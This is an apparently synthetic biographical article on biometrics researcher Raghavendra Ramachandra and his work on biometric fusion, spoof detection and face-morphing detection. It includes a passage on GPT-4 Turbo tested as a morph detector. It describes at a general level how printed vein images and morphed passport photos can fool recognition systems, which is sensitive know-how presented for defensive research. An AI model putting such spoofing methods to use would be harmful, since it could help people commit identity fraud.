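# Raghavendra Ramachandra: career and research of a biometrics professor at NTNU in Gjøvik

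## Training in India, France and Italy, to 2012

Raghavendra Ramachandra is a professor of information security at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Gjøvik. He works on biometrics, the recognition of people by their bodies. Most of his research is on how impostors fool systems that recognise faces, eyes and fingers, and how software can detect them. His NTNU staff page lists the generation and detection of fake faces among his specialities. Many of his earlier papers give his name in reverse order, as "Ramachandra Raghavendra" or "R. Raghavendra".

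### Basic concepts

Biometric verification checks a claimed identity. A traveller who lays a passport on the reader at an automatic border gate claims to be its holder. A camera photographs the traveller's face, and software compares the photo with the one stored in the passport and computes a comparison score, which measures how alike the two are. The gate's operator sets a threshold that the score must reach. If the threshold is 0.60, a score of 0.72 opens the gate and a score of 0.41 does not. Light, age and pose change how a face looks from one picture to the next, so every threshold leads to some errors. Raising the threshold lets fewer impostors through but turns away more rightful holders.

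In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake or altered body feature. For example, a thief might hold a printed photograph of a phone's owner up to the phone's camera. The comparison score doesn't prevent this, because a good print looks enough like the owner to score well. Systems therefore need separate software for presentation attack detection (PAD), which decides whether the feature in front of the sensor is live and genuine.

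Face morphing is a different trick that blends two or more faces into one image, which may match each of those people. For example, a wanted man could blend his portrait with that of a friend who has a clean record, and the friend could use the result to apply for a passport. The passport would be authentic, and the wanted man may be able to travel on it.

Two error rates describe how well a detector works. The missed-attack rate, or APCER (attack presentation classification error rate), is the share of attacks that the detector accepts as genuine. If 200 people hold up printed photographs and the detector accepts 10 of them, the APCER is 5%. The false-alarm rate, or BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate), is the share of genuine samples that the detector wrongly flags as attacks. If it rejects 10 of 500 honest users, the BPCER is 2%. Making a detector stricter lowers the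 APCER but raises the BPCER, so each rate is hard to interpret without the other.

APCER also depends on which attacks are counted. A detector that stops all of 100 printed photographs but misses 5 of 10 silicone masks has an average APCER of about 4.5%, even though its error rate for masks is 50%. APCER is therefore usually calculated separately for each kind of attack.

### Education and first posts

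Ramachandra's own *Curriculum vitae with track record* is the source for his early posts. He worked at Cusat Solutions in India from 2000 to 2002 and took a master's degree at Visvesvaraya Technological University, in the south Indian state of Karnataka, in 2004. He then taught there as an associate professor until 2007, giving courses including computer security, digital signal processing, embedded systems and C programming, and supervised 18 bachelor's theses.

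From 2007 to 2010 he supervised master's theses at the University of Mysore, also in Karnataka, and in 2009 he won a full scholarship to a biometrics summer school. He received his doctorate in 2010. His CV lists two institutions for it, Mysore and TELECOM SudParis, an engineering school near Paris, but does not show whether they awarded it jointly or whether he was a Mysore student who spent time in France.

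The supervisors were probably G. Hemantha Kumar, professor of computer science at Mysore, and Bernadette Dorizzi of TELECOM SudParis. The dblp bibliography *Ramachandra Raghavendra* lists papers that each wrote with Ramachandra in these years, usually with a third researcher, Ashok Rao. (It also lists two combinatorics papers from 2004 and 2006, which may well be by a namesake.) Hemantha Kumar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists *Some Robust Algorithms For Person Verification Using Multimodal Biometrics* among the doctoral theses completed under his supervision. This thesis is probably Ramachandra's, because the title matches his research at the time very closely, but the list doesn't name the students and includes a second thesis on biometric systems that use several traits.

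### Combining a face and a palm

"Multimodal" means that a system uses more than one body feature. Others at Mysore also worked on the subject, and Hemantha Kumar and Imran (2010) surveyed it in *Research Avenues in Multimodal Biometrics* in the year of Ramachandra's doctorate. Using two features helps because a face in bad light may give a poor score while the same person's palm gives a good one, and because an impostor has to fake both at once. The difficulty is combining the evidence, which researchers call fusion, and a large part of it is deciding at what stage to do so.

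Sensor-level fusion merges the face and palm pictures into one before any other processing. In feature-level fusion, software first turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its texture, then joins the lists. In score-level fusion, the system compares the face and the palm separately and merges only the two comparison scores. Merging later is simpler, but the system has discarded more detail by then.

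Ramachandra and his co-authors tried all of these. At the score level, *Multimodal Biometric Score Fusion Using Gaussian Mixture Model and Monte Carlo Method* (2010) addressed the problems that researchers often have few scores to learn from and that the scores rarely follow a bell curve. A Gaussian mixture model describes an irregular spread of values as the sum of several bell curves. Monte Carlo sampling, which draws random values from a model, then helps test whether a set of scores looks more like a genuine user's or an impostor's. In 2011 Ramachandra also combined palmprints with speech for 150 users, adding six types of noise to the palm images and merging the two scores by a weighted sum.

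Fusion at the earlier stages involves a lot of data. The texture description of one face can contain many thousands of numbers, a palm adds as many again, and many of them are noise. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so Ramachandra repeatedly used particle swarm optimisation to choose which numbers to keep.

### Particle swarm optimisation

Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) is a method for finding the lowest or highest value of a function by trial and error. As *Multi-object Tracking using PSO on Target Interactions* explains, it keeps a population of trial solutions, uses chance, and needs no derivatives, so it works even when there is no formula for the function's slope.

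Each trial solution is a "particle" with a position *x* and a velocity *v*. The procedure begins by scattering the particles at random and scoring every position with a fitness function, which measures how good a solution is. Each particle keeps a record of the best position it has visited, *p*, and the swarm keeps a record of the best that any particle has visited, *g*. Then every particle moves according to two formulas:

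*v* (new) = *ω* · *v* + *c*₁ · *r*₁ · (*p* − *x*) + *c*₂ · *r*₂ · (*g* − *x*)

*x* (new) = *x* + *v* (new)

The first term is inertia, which keeps the particle moving in its old direction, damped by *ω*. The second term pulls it back towards its own best position, and the third pulls it towards the swarm's best. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ set the strength of these two pulls, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1 that keep the particles from all taking the same path. After the move, the procedure scores the new positions, updates *p* and *g*, and repeats until the results stop improving.

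In an invented example, the system computes a fused score as *x* times the face score plus (1 − *x*) times the palm score, and PSO uses four comparisons to find a good weight *x*.

| Comparison | Face score | Palm score | Fused score at *x* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, same person | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.725 |
| B, same person | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.700 |
| C, different people | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.450 |
| D, different people | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.475 |

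Neither the face nor the palm is enough alone, because the strangers in C score higher than the genuine user in A on the face, and D scores higher than B on the palm. The fitness here is the gap between the lowest same-person score and the highest different-people score. A wide gap leaves room for a safe threshold.

Two particles start at *x* = 0.20 and *x* = 0.80, where the gaps are 0.06 and 0.02, so the swarm's best position, *g*, is 0.20. In this example, *ω* = 0.5, *c*₁ = *c*₂ = 1, and every random number is fixed at 0.5 to keep the arithmetic short. The first particle has a starting velocity of 0.20 and is already at both its own best position and the swarm's, so only inertia moves it: 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, which takes it to 0.30. The second starts at rest, so only the pull of the swarm's best moves it: 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.80) = −0.30, which takes it to 0.50. The gap there is 0.225, by far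 the best so far, so *g* moves to 0.50. Two rounds later the first particle reaches 0.55, with a gap of about 0.23, close to the true optimum at a weight of 0.53 and a gap of 0.24.

Anyone could find a single weight by trying a hundred values in turn. PSO becomes useful when a position consists of thousands of numbers, one for each feature. A common variant selects features instead of weighting them. It makes each number a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop) and uses the velocity to set the probability of a 1. PSO is not guaranteed to find the best solution, and a selection that works well for the people in the training data may work less well for others.

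### What the fusion papers found

In *Multisensor biometric evidence fusion of face and palmprint for person authentication*, Raghavendra, Rao and Hemantha Kumar (2009) used PSO to fuse face and palm images at the sensor stage. They first split the images into wavelet coefficients, numbers that record the coarse and fine detail at each place in a picture. They then used PSO to select the most informative coefficients from both and combined these into a new image. A statistical method extracted the features that best separate one person from another, and the system accepted or rejected the user according to the nearest stored example.

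*Designing efficient fusion schemes for multimodal biometric systems using face and palmprint* (2011), which Ramachandra wrote with Dorizzi, Rao and Hemantha Kumar, is the fullest comparison of the fusion stages. The four extracted features from face and palmprint images with log-Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction and so suit the creases of a palm and the lines of a face. They then compared feature-level fusion with an optimised form of the more usual score-level fusion. Feature-level fusion did 6% better in both verification and closed identification, where the system must pick a person out of a list known to contain them. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) considerably reduced the number of features with no loss of performance.

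The test set was 250 "virtual people", each made by pairing one person's face from the public FRGC (Face Recognition Grand Challenge) collection with another person's palm from the public PolyU (Hong Kong Polytechnic University) collection. This was a common way to work around the shortage of data, and the 2009 paper also used 250 virtual users. It assumes that the quality of someone's face picture is unrelated to the quality of their palm picture. In a real installation, a hurried user or a dirty sensor booth could spoil both pictures, and the gain from fusion would shrink. Both collections also contain only genuine samples, so the 6% is a gain in telling people apart and is no evidence that a fused system resists fakes.

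Other researchers also used PSO. *An Adaptive Multimodal Biometrics System using PSO* describes work in which Kanhangad and colleagues used it to choose the rule for combining the decisions of several sensors, and the operating point of each sensor, to minimise a given cost function. Ramachandra and his co-authors applied PSO at an earlier stage of processing, to the images and features, and in 2011 also used it to merge near-infrared and visible-light pictures of the same face.

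### Crowds in Genoa

From 2010 to 2012 Ramachandra was a postdoctoral researcher at the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa. There he moved from identifying individuals to detecting trouble in video of crowds, working with new co-authors Alessio Del Bue, Marco Cristani and Vittorio Murino. Both crowd papers of 2011 use PSO, the same kind of optimisation method as his earlier work.

They start from the social force model, which treats pedestrians a little like particles in physics. A person has a velocity they would like to have and a velocity they actually have, and tends to close the difference over a short reaction time *τ*. Any acceleration that this wish does not account for must come from the surroundings, chiefly from other people. For a person of unit mass,

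interaction force = actual acceleration − (desired velocity − actual velocity) / *τ*

If someone wants to walk at 1.5 metres per second but shuffles steadily at 0.5, and their reaction time is half a second, the interaction force on them is 0 − 1.0 / 0.5 = −2. The force is negative because the crowd is holding them back. Such forces jump when people flee or collide.

The method does not track individual pedestrians, which is nearly impossible in a dense crowd. In *Abnormal crowd behavior detection by social force optimization* (2011), the four researchers scattered particles at random over the video frame and used PSO to move them towards the areas of main image motion. Each particle's position is a location in the frame, whereas in the fusion work it was a choice of features. The fitness function also differs. In *Optimizing Interaction Force for Global Anomaly Detection in Crowded Scenes*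 (2011), PSO minimises the interaction force, so the swarm settles on the crowd's most widespread, typical behaviour, and behaviour that departs from it stands out. A fixed threshold separates normal from abnormal behaviour for global anomalies, which involve the whole scene.

The researchers tested the global method on two public collections, UMN and PETS 2009, and on a harder set of videos from the internet. They reported that it beat every existing algorithm they compared it with. The internet videos are the better test, because UMN consists of staged scenes in which people walk around and then suddenly run, which is fairly easy to detect. A fixed threshold is still a weakness, since jostling that would indicate panic in a quiet square may be ordinary at a station. *Anomaly Detection in Crowded Scenes*, a 2013 book chapter, extended the approach to local anomalies, which are confined to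 one part of the picture.

Ramachandra continued his biometrics research alone during his years in Italy. *Feature level fusion of face and palmprint using Gaussian mixture model* (Raghavendra, 2011) addresses systems that have only a single sample to work from. The method stacks the log-Gabor textures of face and palm, fits a Gaussian mixture to them to obtain several transformations of the same data, and analyses each one separately to get more information from the sample. In July 2012, at a conference in Piraeus, he returned to particle swarm optimisation, which he had used earlier, with *PSO Based Framework for Weighted Feature Level Fusion of Face and Palmprint*. Christoph Busch, one of the editors of the 2011 conference volume, became Ramachandra's most frequent co-author after Ramachandra moved to Gjøvik in 2012.

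## Gjøvik, 2012 to 2017: detecting fake faces, eyes and fingers

In 2012 Ramachandra moved from Genoa to Gjøvik University College in southern Norway, which merged into NTNU in January 2016. His 2015 papers give the college's old name, while Norwegian SciTech News' *Faster airport queues with facial recognition* (2016), published the month of the merger, places him at "NTNU in Gjøvik".

He joined the Norwegian Biometrics Laboratory (NBL), which opened in spring 2011, according to the European Association for Biometrics' *Norwegian Biometrics Laboratory Annual Workshop 2026* (2026). NTNU's *Norwegian Biometrics Laboratory* lists subjects ranging from faces, fingerprints and ears to the way people walk, type or move a mouse. The first two doctoral graduates on its list defended their theses in autumn 2012, Daniel Hartung on vein patterns and Mohammed Derawi on smartphones. Ramachandra soon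 worked on both subjects.

### Busch and Raja

NTNU lists eleven papers by Ramachandra for 2013. Christoph Busch, the head of the laboratory, co-wrote all of them, and Kiran Raja co-wrote nine. Raja took a master's degree in computer science at Université Jean Monnet in France and NTNU, according to NTNU's *Kiran Bylappa Raja*. He defended his NTNU doctoral thesis on recognising people by the eye region in November 2016 and is now a professor in the university's computer science department.

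The papers don't list individual contributions, so the best clues are author order and the earlier work the papers built on. Raja is first author of four joint papers from 2014, all on the iris or the area around the eye, which suggests he led that research. Ramachandra comes first on most of the papers about new cameras and sensors. Busch's influence is easiest to trace in vein recognition, where the group's 2014 method modifies one he had published with Hartung and others in 2012. The three also wrote a 2016 paper on detecting morphed faces.

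### Passports, immigration and remote access

FIDELITY, an EU project on electronic passports, ran from 2012 to January 2016. Ramachandra's CV lists him as its contact person in Gjøvik and a work package leader. The Gjøvik researchers worked on face, iris and finger-vein recognition, on privacy, and on searching large fingerprint collections. In December 2015 the company Safran Morpho demonstrated the project's face recognition in Brussels and planned to test the technology at several airports. Ramachandra told Norwegian SciTech News that the databases did not store people's movements and that a hacker could not reconstruct the data from them. The news article doesn't mention any independent test of these claims.

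In 2014 and 2015 he was principal investigator of a project on large-scale face recognition for the Norwegian Directorate of Immigration and the Norwegian ID Centre. The CV describes its purpose only as secure face solutions for immigration.

The Research Council of Norway funded SWAN (Secure Access Control over Wide Area Networks), which ran from 2015 until 2020 or 2021 with Ramachandra as co-principal investigator. The project aimed to develop affordable biometric access control that would resist presentation attacks and protect privacy. Remote access needs protection from such attacks because no guard is there to notice a user holding up a photograph. In the same period Ramachandra, Raja, Busch and Martin Stokkenes published work on smartphone login by face and eye.

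### Refocusing a photograph

An ordinary camera records how much light reaches each point of its sensor. A light-field camera has an array of tiny lenses in front of the sensor and also records the direction of each ray. Software can use these directions to work out how the picture would have looked with the lens focused nearer or farther away.

Eight of the eleven papers from 2013 use light-field cameras, but for recognising people. In 2014 the group began using them to detect fakes. The method for faces has four steps:

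1. The camera takes a single exposure.
2. Software renders it as several images, each focused at a different depth.
3. A face detector finds the face in each image.
4. The software measures how the focus varies between the images.

The tip of a real nose is several centimetres closer to the camera than the ears, so the two are sharpest in different images. On a printed photograph or a tablet screen they lie in the same plane, so both are sharpest in the same image. The group also tried a simpler rule based only on the number of depth images the camera produces from one exposure.

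Raghavendra, Raja and Busch (2015), in *Presentation Attack Detection for Face Recognition Using Light Field Camera*, tested the approach on 80 people, using laser prints, inkjet prints and pictures on a tablet as attacks. A 2019 review, *Light Fields for Face Analysis*, lists 80 genuine images and 2,400 attack images in the collection and reports an average error of 4.01% to 5.27%, depending on the attack. This is the mean of the missed-attack rate (APCER) and the false-alarm rate (BPCER), so an average of 4% could mean that both rates were 4%, or that there were no missed attacks and 8% false alarms. The international standard for such tests has since deprecated this average. With only 80 genuine images, each false alarm adds 1.25 percentage points to the BPCER.

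Raghavendra and Busch had already applied the same idea to photographs of eyes taken in ordinary light, in *Presentation attack detection on visible spectrum iris recognition* (2014). Their dataset covered 104 eyes from 52 people, and they attacked the system with prints and with images shown on an iPad and a Samsung tablet. Their lowest average error was 0.5%.

Other researchers got good results from the same kind of camera with other methods. In *Face Liveness Detection Using a Light Field Camera* (November 2014), Kim and colleagues analysed the raw pattern behind the tiny lenses and reported an average error of 0.89% for tablet attacks against a plain background. They also tested warped prints, which are harder to detect because a bent sheet has some depth. In *Advanced Face Presentation Attack Detection on Light Field Database* (2018), Chiesa and Dugelay used depth maps to measure depth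 at 68 points of the face, and their average error was below 1%. The groups used different photographs and fakes, so their error rates can't be used to rank the methods.

All of these methods have trouble with fakes that aren't flat. *Face Presentation Attack Detection in Learned Color-liked Space* (2018) describes wearable 3D masks as a challenge for any method that relies on depth data, and the 2019 review found no comparative light-field benchmark that included sophisticated silicone masks. The hardware was also a problem, because almost all the face collections came from cameras made by Lytro, an American company that ceased operations in March 2018.

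### Filming the blood in a finger

Near-infrared light can pass through a finger, but haemoglobin in the blood absorbs more of it, as Raghavendra, Raja and colleagues explained in a 2019 paper on a later sensor. The veins therefore show up as dark lines.

Raghavendra, Raja and colleagues built a device for FIDELITY that captures finger veins and fingerprints with one camera (*A low-cost multimodal Biometric Sensor to capture Finger Vein and Fingerprint*, 2014). It fits in a box of 18 by 11 by 7 centimetres. Forty infrared LEDs shine through the finger to reveal the veins, and visible light reflected from the surface shows the fingerprint. The user holds the finger in place without pressing it on anything, because pressure distorts the veins.

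The researchers collected 1,500 samples from 150 fingers of 41 people and set aside 90 of the fingers for testing. The equal error rate, the error at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people equally often, was nearly 7% for fingerprints and 1.74% for veins. A weighted sum of the two scores reduced it to 0.78%. Each fingerprint came from the same finger as the veins, whereas Ramachandra's earlier fusion papers used "virtual people". However, everyone gave all their samples in a single session, and samples taken months apart would probably match less well. About 90% of the volunteers were between 20 and 35.

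That study tested recognition only. In *Finger vein Liveness Detection Using Motion Magnification* (2015), Raghavendra, Avinash and colleagues tested whether fakes could fool the laboratory's vein sensor. They printed infrared pictures of 300 fingers from 100 people and mounted the prints on thick plastic, which blocked the sensor's own light. A separate lamp lit the prints for the camera. Without liveness detection, the system accepted about 91% of the inkjet prints and 92% of the laser prints as the real finger.

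Their defence checks for blood flow. The sensor records 25 frames of the finger in 1.67 seconds. Software crops each frame to the finger and splits it into layers of coarse and fine detail. In each layer, it isolates small changes over time within a chosen frequency range, multiplies them by 250 and adds them back to the picture. This makes the otherwise invisible movement in a real finger obvious, while a print stays almost still.

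The software then compares the first and last frames and estimates how far each pixel has moved horizontally (*Mx*) and vertically (*My*). It adds up the distances over the whole picture:

motion = sum over all pixels of √(*Mx*² + *My*²)

A pixel that has moved 3 units across and 4 up adds 5 to the total. If the total reaches a fixed threshold, the system treats the finger as real. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

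The researchers set the threshold on 50 fingers and tested on the other 250. They also reprogrammed four methods from a 2015 competition, which judge the texture of single frames, and ran them on the same data. The results for inkjet prints were:

| Method | APCER | BPCER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riesz transform | 9.2% | 84.4% | 46.8% |
| Local binary patterns | 34.4% | 2.4% | 18.4% |
| Binarised statistical features | 20.0% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
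| Local phase quantisation with Weber descriptor | 22.8% | 0.4% | 11.6% |
| Motion magnification (the new method) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The new method missed 6 of 250 prints and rejected 5 of 250 real fingers. For laser prints, its average error was 3.6%. It did much better than the other methods, though their inventors might have tuned them better. The Riesz method, for example, seems to have been badly set up for this sensor, since its false-alarm rate was 84.4%. A bigger limitation is that all the attacks used printed pictures. A video of someone's veins would also show movement, and so might a print held in an unsteady hand.

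The group later built a prototype that combined both ideas. Norwegian SciTech News' *Blood vessels prove you're you* describes a small sensor that films at 80 frames a second and checks that fingerprint and veins match and that blood is flowing. Ramachandra imagined a corridor where travellers swipe a finger without stopping. Such a quick scan may make blood flow harder to detect, because 25 frames take only about 0.3 seconds, less than a typical heartbeat. The article gives no error rates.

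The 2015 results support a narrower claim than Ramachandra's statement to the news site that "faking veins is very difficult". A vein pattern is difficult to steal because it is invisible to the naked eye and leaves no trace on a glass or a door handle. But anyone with an infrared picture of the finger can make a convincing copy with an office printer, and security then depends on the blood-flow check.

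### Attacks that a detector has never seen

Most detectors learn from real and fake samples. A detector trained on inkjet prints may rely on the fine pattern of ink dots, which a mask or a screen doesn't have. In 2015, Raghavendra and colleagues argued that the competition methods had this weakness, because texture features are sensitive to noise and so less robust on unseen attacks. Measuring blood flow or depth avoids some of the problem, because these properties of a living body don't depend on how a particular fake was made. But these methods rely on the fake being still or flat.

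In 2017 Ramachandra and Busch published a survey, *Presentation Attack Detection Methods for Face Recognition Systems*, in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*. Two years earlier, in the light-field paper, Raghavendra and colleagues had written that no technique was superior because attacks kept becoming more sophisticated. Generalisation, meaning how well a detector works on attacks, cameras or data it was not trained on, has remained one of Ramachandra's main subjects. The papers NTNU lists include a 2023 study of whether deep-learning features for contactless fingerprints generalise, a 2025 paper on a face attack detector that uses 3D point clouds to improve generalisation, and a 2026 analysis of how large pretrained vision models fail on unfamiliar iris attacks. Other researchers are still working on the problem, and *A survey of deep learning for face presentation attack detection* (2025)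 reviews some models designed to generalise.

Test collections have also become more varied. *Does complimentary information from multispectral imaging improve face presentation attack detection?* (2023) uses a collection that covers 145 people in nine bands of light and has eight kinds of fake: two prints, four screens and two rigid masks. The 2015 light-field collection had three kinds, all flat. Even with a varied collection, researchers have to leave one kind of fake out of the training data and report the error on it separately to show how a detector handles something new.

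### From researcher to professor

It isn't clear when Ramachandra became a professor. According to his CV, he was a senior researcher from 2012 to 2017 and has been a professor since 2017. But Norwegian SciTech News called him a "postdoctoral fellow" in January 2016 and an "associate professor" in its undated article on finger veins.

The finger-vein article must date from 2016 or later, because it refers to NTNU in Gjøvik. It probably dates from 2016, 2017 or soon after, since it also gives Ramachandra's affiliation as the Center for Cyber and Information Security, which funded a finger-sensor project listed in his CV for those two years. He was probably an associate professor for a time before his full professorship, with the CV omitting this step, though the news site may have used the wrong title. None of these sources is an appointment record, so the CV's 2017 date for the promotion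 is unconfirmed.

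## Detecting morphed and synthetic faces, 2016 to 2026

Much of Ramachandra's later research builds on a discovery made in FIDELITY, the EU passport project he worked on from 2012. In 2014 Matteo Ferrara, Annalisa Franco and Davide Maltoni, who worked on the same project, published "The magic passport", the first demonstration that two people can share one passport if its photo blends both their faces. Busch (2019) traces the idea to a conference presentation in 2004, and a draft international standard listed morphed photos as a weakness of biometric systems in 2009.

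The trick works because a morph can score above a border gate's threshold for both people. If the threshold is 0.60 and an honest traveller usually scores 0.85, each of the two might score only 0.70, which is still enough to open the gate. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would stop them both, but also many honest travellers whose photos are old or badly lit.

Someone can submit a morphed photo when applying for a passport. Many countries still take printed photos and paper forms (Zhang, Ramachandra and colleagues, *ChatGPT Encounters Morphing Attack Detection*, 2025), so the applicant supplies the picture.

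### With and without a second photo

Morphing attack detection (MAD) means deciding whether a face image is a morph. A single-image detector uses only the suspect photo, which is usually all a passport office has. A differential detector also uses a trusted live photo, such as the one an automatic border gate takes.

The second photo helps a great deal. The first differential method, according to *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022), tried to reverse the morphing. *MorDeephy* (2022) credits this approach to Ferrara and colleagues. In simplified form, if the passport photo *M* is an equal blend of the faces *A* and *B*, then

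*M* = ½*A* + ½*B*, so 2*M* − *A* = *B*

When *A* stands at the gate, the software subtracts his live photo from the passport photo *M*, leaving someone else's face, which doesn't match him. If the passport photo isn't morphed, *M* is *A*, and the subtraction gives *A* back. The result is never this clean because real photos differ in pose and lighting. Other differential methods measure how far landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the mouth have shifted between the two photos.

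### Texture, deep features and the printer, 2016 to 2018

In September 2016, Ramachandra, Raja and Busch published *Detecting Morphed Face Images*, on detecting morphs from single photos. *R-FLoRA* (Ramachandra, 2026) places it among the early methods that used hand-designed texture descriptions. Morphing averages two faces whose pores and wrinkles don't line up, which weakens the fine texture and can leave faint double edges around the irises and nostrils. One common description, binarised statistical image features, applies a set of small filters at every pixel and records only whether each response is positive or negative. Eight filters give 256 possible codes, and a classifier learns how often each code occurs in genuine photos and in morphs. Ramachandra's group had already tested this kind of feature on printed finger-vein images in 2015.

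In 2017 the three researchers and a new co-author described face images using features from neural networks that others had already trained on different pictures (*Transferable Deep-CNN Features for Detecting Digital and Print-Scanned Morphed Face Images*). Only the classifier that uses these features then has to be trained on morphs, which suits a field with few training examples.

The 2017 paper also covered morphs that had been printed and scanned, as happens when an office digitises a paper photo. Printing replaces the pixels with dots of ink, and scanning adds blur and noise. This removes some of the faint traces of blending and gives genuine photos and morphs the same new texture. It also defeats detectors that rely on the noise pattern of the original camera's sensor, because the scanner leaves its own pattern instead.

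By then fake faces were also appearing in videos. In *Fake Face Detection Methods*, Khodabakhsh, Ramachandra and colleagues (2018) tested whether texture-based and deep-learning detectors could generalise across different kinds of fake. They collected more than 53,000 images from 150 videos, some computer-generated and others tampered with, and added over 3,200 images from a face-swapping phone app. The collection is less varied than its size suggests, because each video supplied about 350 images on average and neighbouring frames look nearly the same.

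### A benchmark with hidden test data

Until then, each research group had mostly tested on morphs it had made itself. SOTAMD (State Of The Art of Morph Detection), an EU project that ran from 2019 to 2021 according to Ramachandra's CV, was meant to provide a common test. Ramachandra led one of its work packages. The resulting paper, *Morphing Attack Detection* (Raja, Ferrara and colleagues, 2021), has 22 authors, including Franco, Maltoni, Busch and Ramachandra.

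*Morphing Attack Potential* (2022) describes a collection of 5,748 morphs made from photos of 150 people. The researchers used seven morphing algorithms, with one face contributing either 30% or 50% of the blend, and retouched some morphs by hand to remove visible flaws. They printed and scanned 3,703 of the images and left 2,045 digital. The collection also includes ten photos of each person from a simulated border gate, for testing differential detectors. The *Morphing Attack Detection* project kept its test images secret and ran submitted algorithms on an online platform, so developers couldn't tune their software to those images.

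Single-image detectors did very badly. *Face morphing detection in the presence of printing/scanning and heterogeneous image sources* (2019) reports equal error rates of 32% to 54% for four of them. This is the error rate at the threshold where the missed-attack rate (APCER) equals the false-alarm rate (BPCER), and random guessing gives 50%. At a threshold that missed 10% of the morphs, the detectors wrongly flagged between 65% and 100% of genuine photos. Printing was only part of the problem, because the paper's new detector did slightly worse on digital images (39%) than on printed ones (37%). Hand retouching and unfamiliar morphing methods probably contributed too.

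Sushma Venkatesh, a new co-author in 2017, also co-authored the benchmark and became one of Ramachandra's main collaborators on morphs. Venkatesh is the first author of *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (2020), a survey with Ramachandra, Raja and Busch that appeared in a journal in 2021.

Two other papers made the problem look harder. NTNU lists *MIPGAN* under 2021, with Haoyu Zhang as first author and Venkatesh and Ramachandra among the co-authors. The method uses a neural network to generate a new face that resembles both people, so there are no blended pixels for a detector to find. *Algorithmic Fairness in Face Morphing Attack Detection* (Ramachandra, Raja and Busch, 2021) found that six single-image detectors all performed unequally across four ethnic groups. For example, after training on all the groups, one detector set to miss 5% of morphs wrongly flagged 9% of genuine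 African faces and 27% of genuine Chinese faces, though differences between the photo collections may explain part of this gap.

### PoolAtnRes: comparing two photos

In *PoolAtnRes*, Ramachandra, Venkatesh and Li (2025) returned to differential detection with a neural network designed for it. The network passes the data through three kinds of block in turn. The first applies small learned filters and pools the responses, which summarises each neighbourhood in fewer numbers. An attention block then gives more weight to the parts of the data most useful for the decision. The last, a residual block, adds its input back to its output so that later processing doesn't lose information from earlier steps.

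The three researchers built a dataset with nine morphing methods and compared PoolAtnRes with three earlier differential detectors. Some tests used morphing methods absent from the training data, as happens at a border when a new morphing tool appears. PoolAtnRes performed best of the four, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether its error rate is low enough for a real border gate.

### Asking ChatGPT

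Another way to handle unseen attacks is to use a general-purpose model that was not trained on morphs, and so can't have specialised in any one kind. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo in a paper that first appeared in March 2025 and was published in a journal in 2026. Zhang and Ramachandra contributed equally to it.

The researchers told the model to act as an image forensics expert and tried eight questions. Some required a yes or no answer, others a probability from 0 to 100 or a list of suspicious features. They asked each question five times and averaged the scores, because the model doesn't always give the same answer.

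Privacy rules kept them from uploading real people's faces to a commercial service, so they used 100 synthetic faces as the "genuine" photos. They added 300 morphs, 100 from each of three methods: conventional blending guided by facial landmarks, MIPGAN-II, and Morph-PIPE, which uses a diffusion model, the technology behind many image generators. They printed and scanned all 400 images on an office machine.

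When asked yes-or-no questions, the model labelled most genuine photos as morphs. Asking it for the probability that a photo was genuine worked best, with equal error rates of 36% for landmark morphs, 47% for MIPGAN-II and 31% for Morph-PIPE, an average of 38%. A much simpler method did almost as well, averaging 38.3%. It used ResNet34, an older network trained to recognise ordinary objects, to measure how far each photo lay from the average of 50 genuine digital faces.

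Zhang and colleagues wrote of "remarkable generalizability", but an error of 38%, even on a hard test, is far too high for any practical use. The result for MIPGAN-II is difficult to interpret because the same image generator produced both the morphs and the "genuine" faces. The model's explanations sounded sensible but weren't reliable. Given a list of possible flaws, it selected inconsistent lighting most often, for genuine photos as well as morphs.

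The study used the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and later models are much more capable. *Towards Zero-Shot Differential Morphing Attack Detection with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a follow-up by Ramachandra and others, tested ChatGPT-4o and Google's Gemini on photo pairs from 54 people, and both still struggled in difficult conditions. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) reports better results from November 2026. With the best prompt, a model caught all 40 MIPGAN-II and all 40 Morph-PIPE morphs but missed 23 of 40 made by landmark blending, the oldest of the three techniques. The perfect scores are uncertain, since a detector that misses 7% of morphs would still catch 40 in a row about one time in 20.

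The EU project iMARS (image Manipulation Attack Resolving Solutions) funded the GPT-4 study. Ramachandra's CV lists him as a work package leader in iMARS and a contributor to EINSTEIN, a project on identity and document fraud. For both projects, it gives the dates 2020 to 2025 and the funding call HORIZON-CL3-2022-BM-01. The call must be wrong for iMARS, because the GPT-4 paper acknowledges grant 883356 from Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme. The call may be right for EINSTEIN, but then the 2020 start date is wrong, because the call dates from 2022.

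### R-FLoRA: adapting a large vision model

R-FLoRA, which Ramachandra published as sole author in 2026, returns to single photos. It builds on CLIP, a large vision model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. CLIP is good at recognising what a picture shows, but the traces of a morph are tiny irregularities in texture, so R-FLoRA measures these separately and uses the measurements to steer CLIP.

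The software applies a Laplacian filter, which responds to abrupt changes in brightness. Along a row of pixels, the filter adds the brightness values of a pixel's two neighbours and subtracts twice the pixel's own value. Smooth shading such as 100, 110, 120 gives 100 + 120 − 220 = 0, while a seam such as 100, 100, 140 gives 100 + 140 − 200 = 40. The software divides the photo into 576 small squares and computes the mean, variance and energy of the filter's response in each.

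It uses these numbers twice. Averaged over the whole photo, they set a gate *g* between 0 and 1, which controls how strongly a small trainable correction acts on the last three layers of CLIP:

output = *T* · *W* + *α* · *g* · *T* · *A* · *B*

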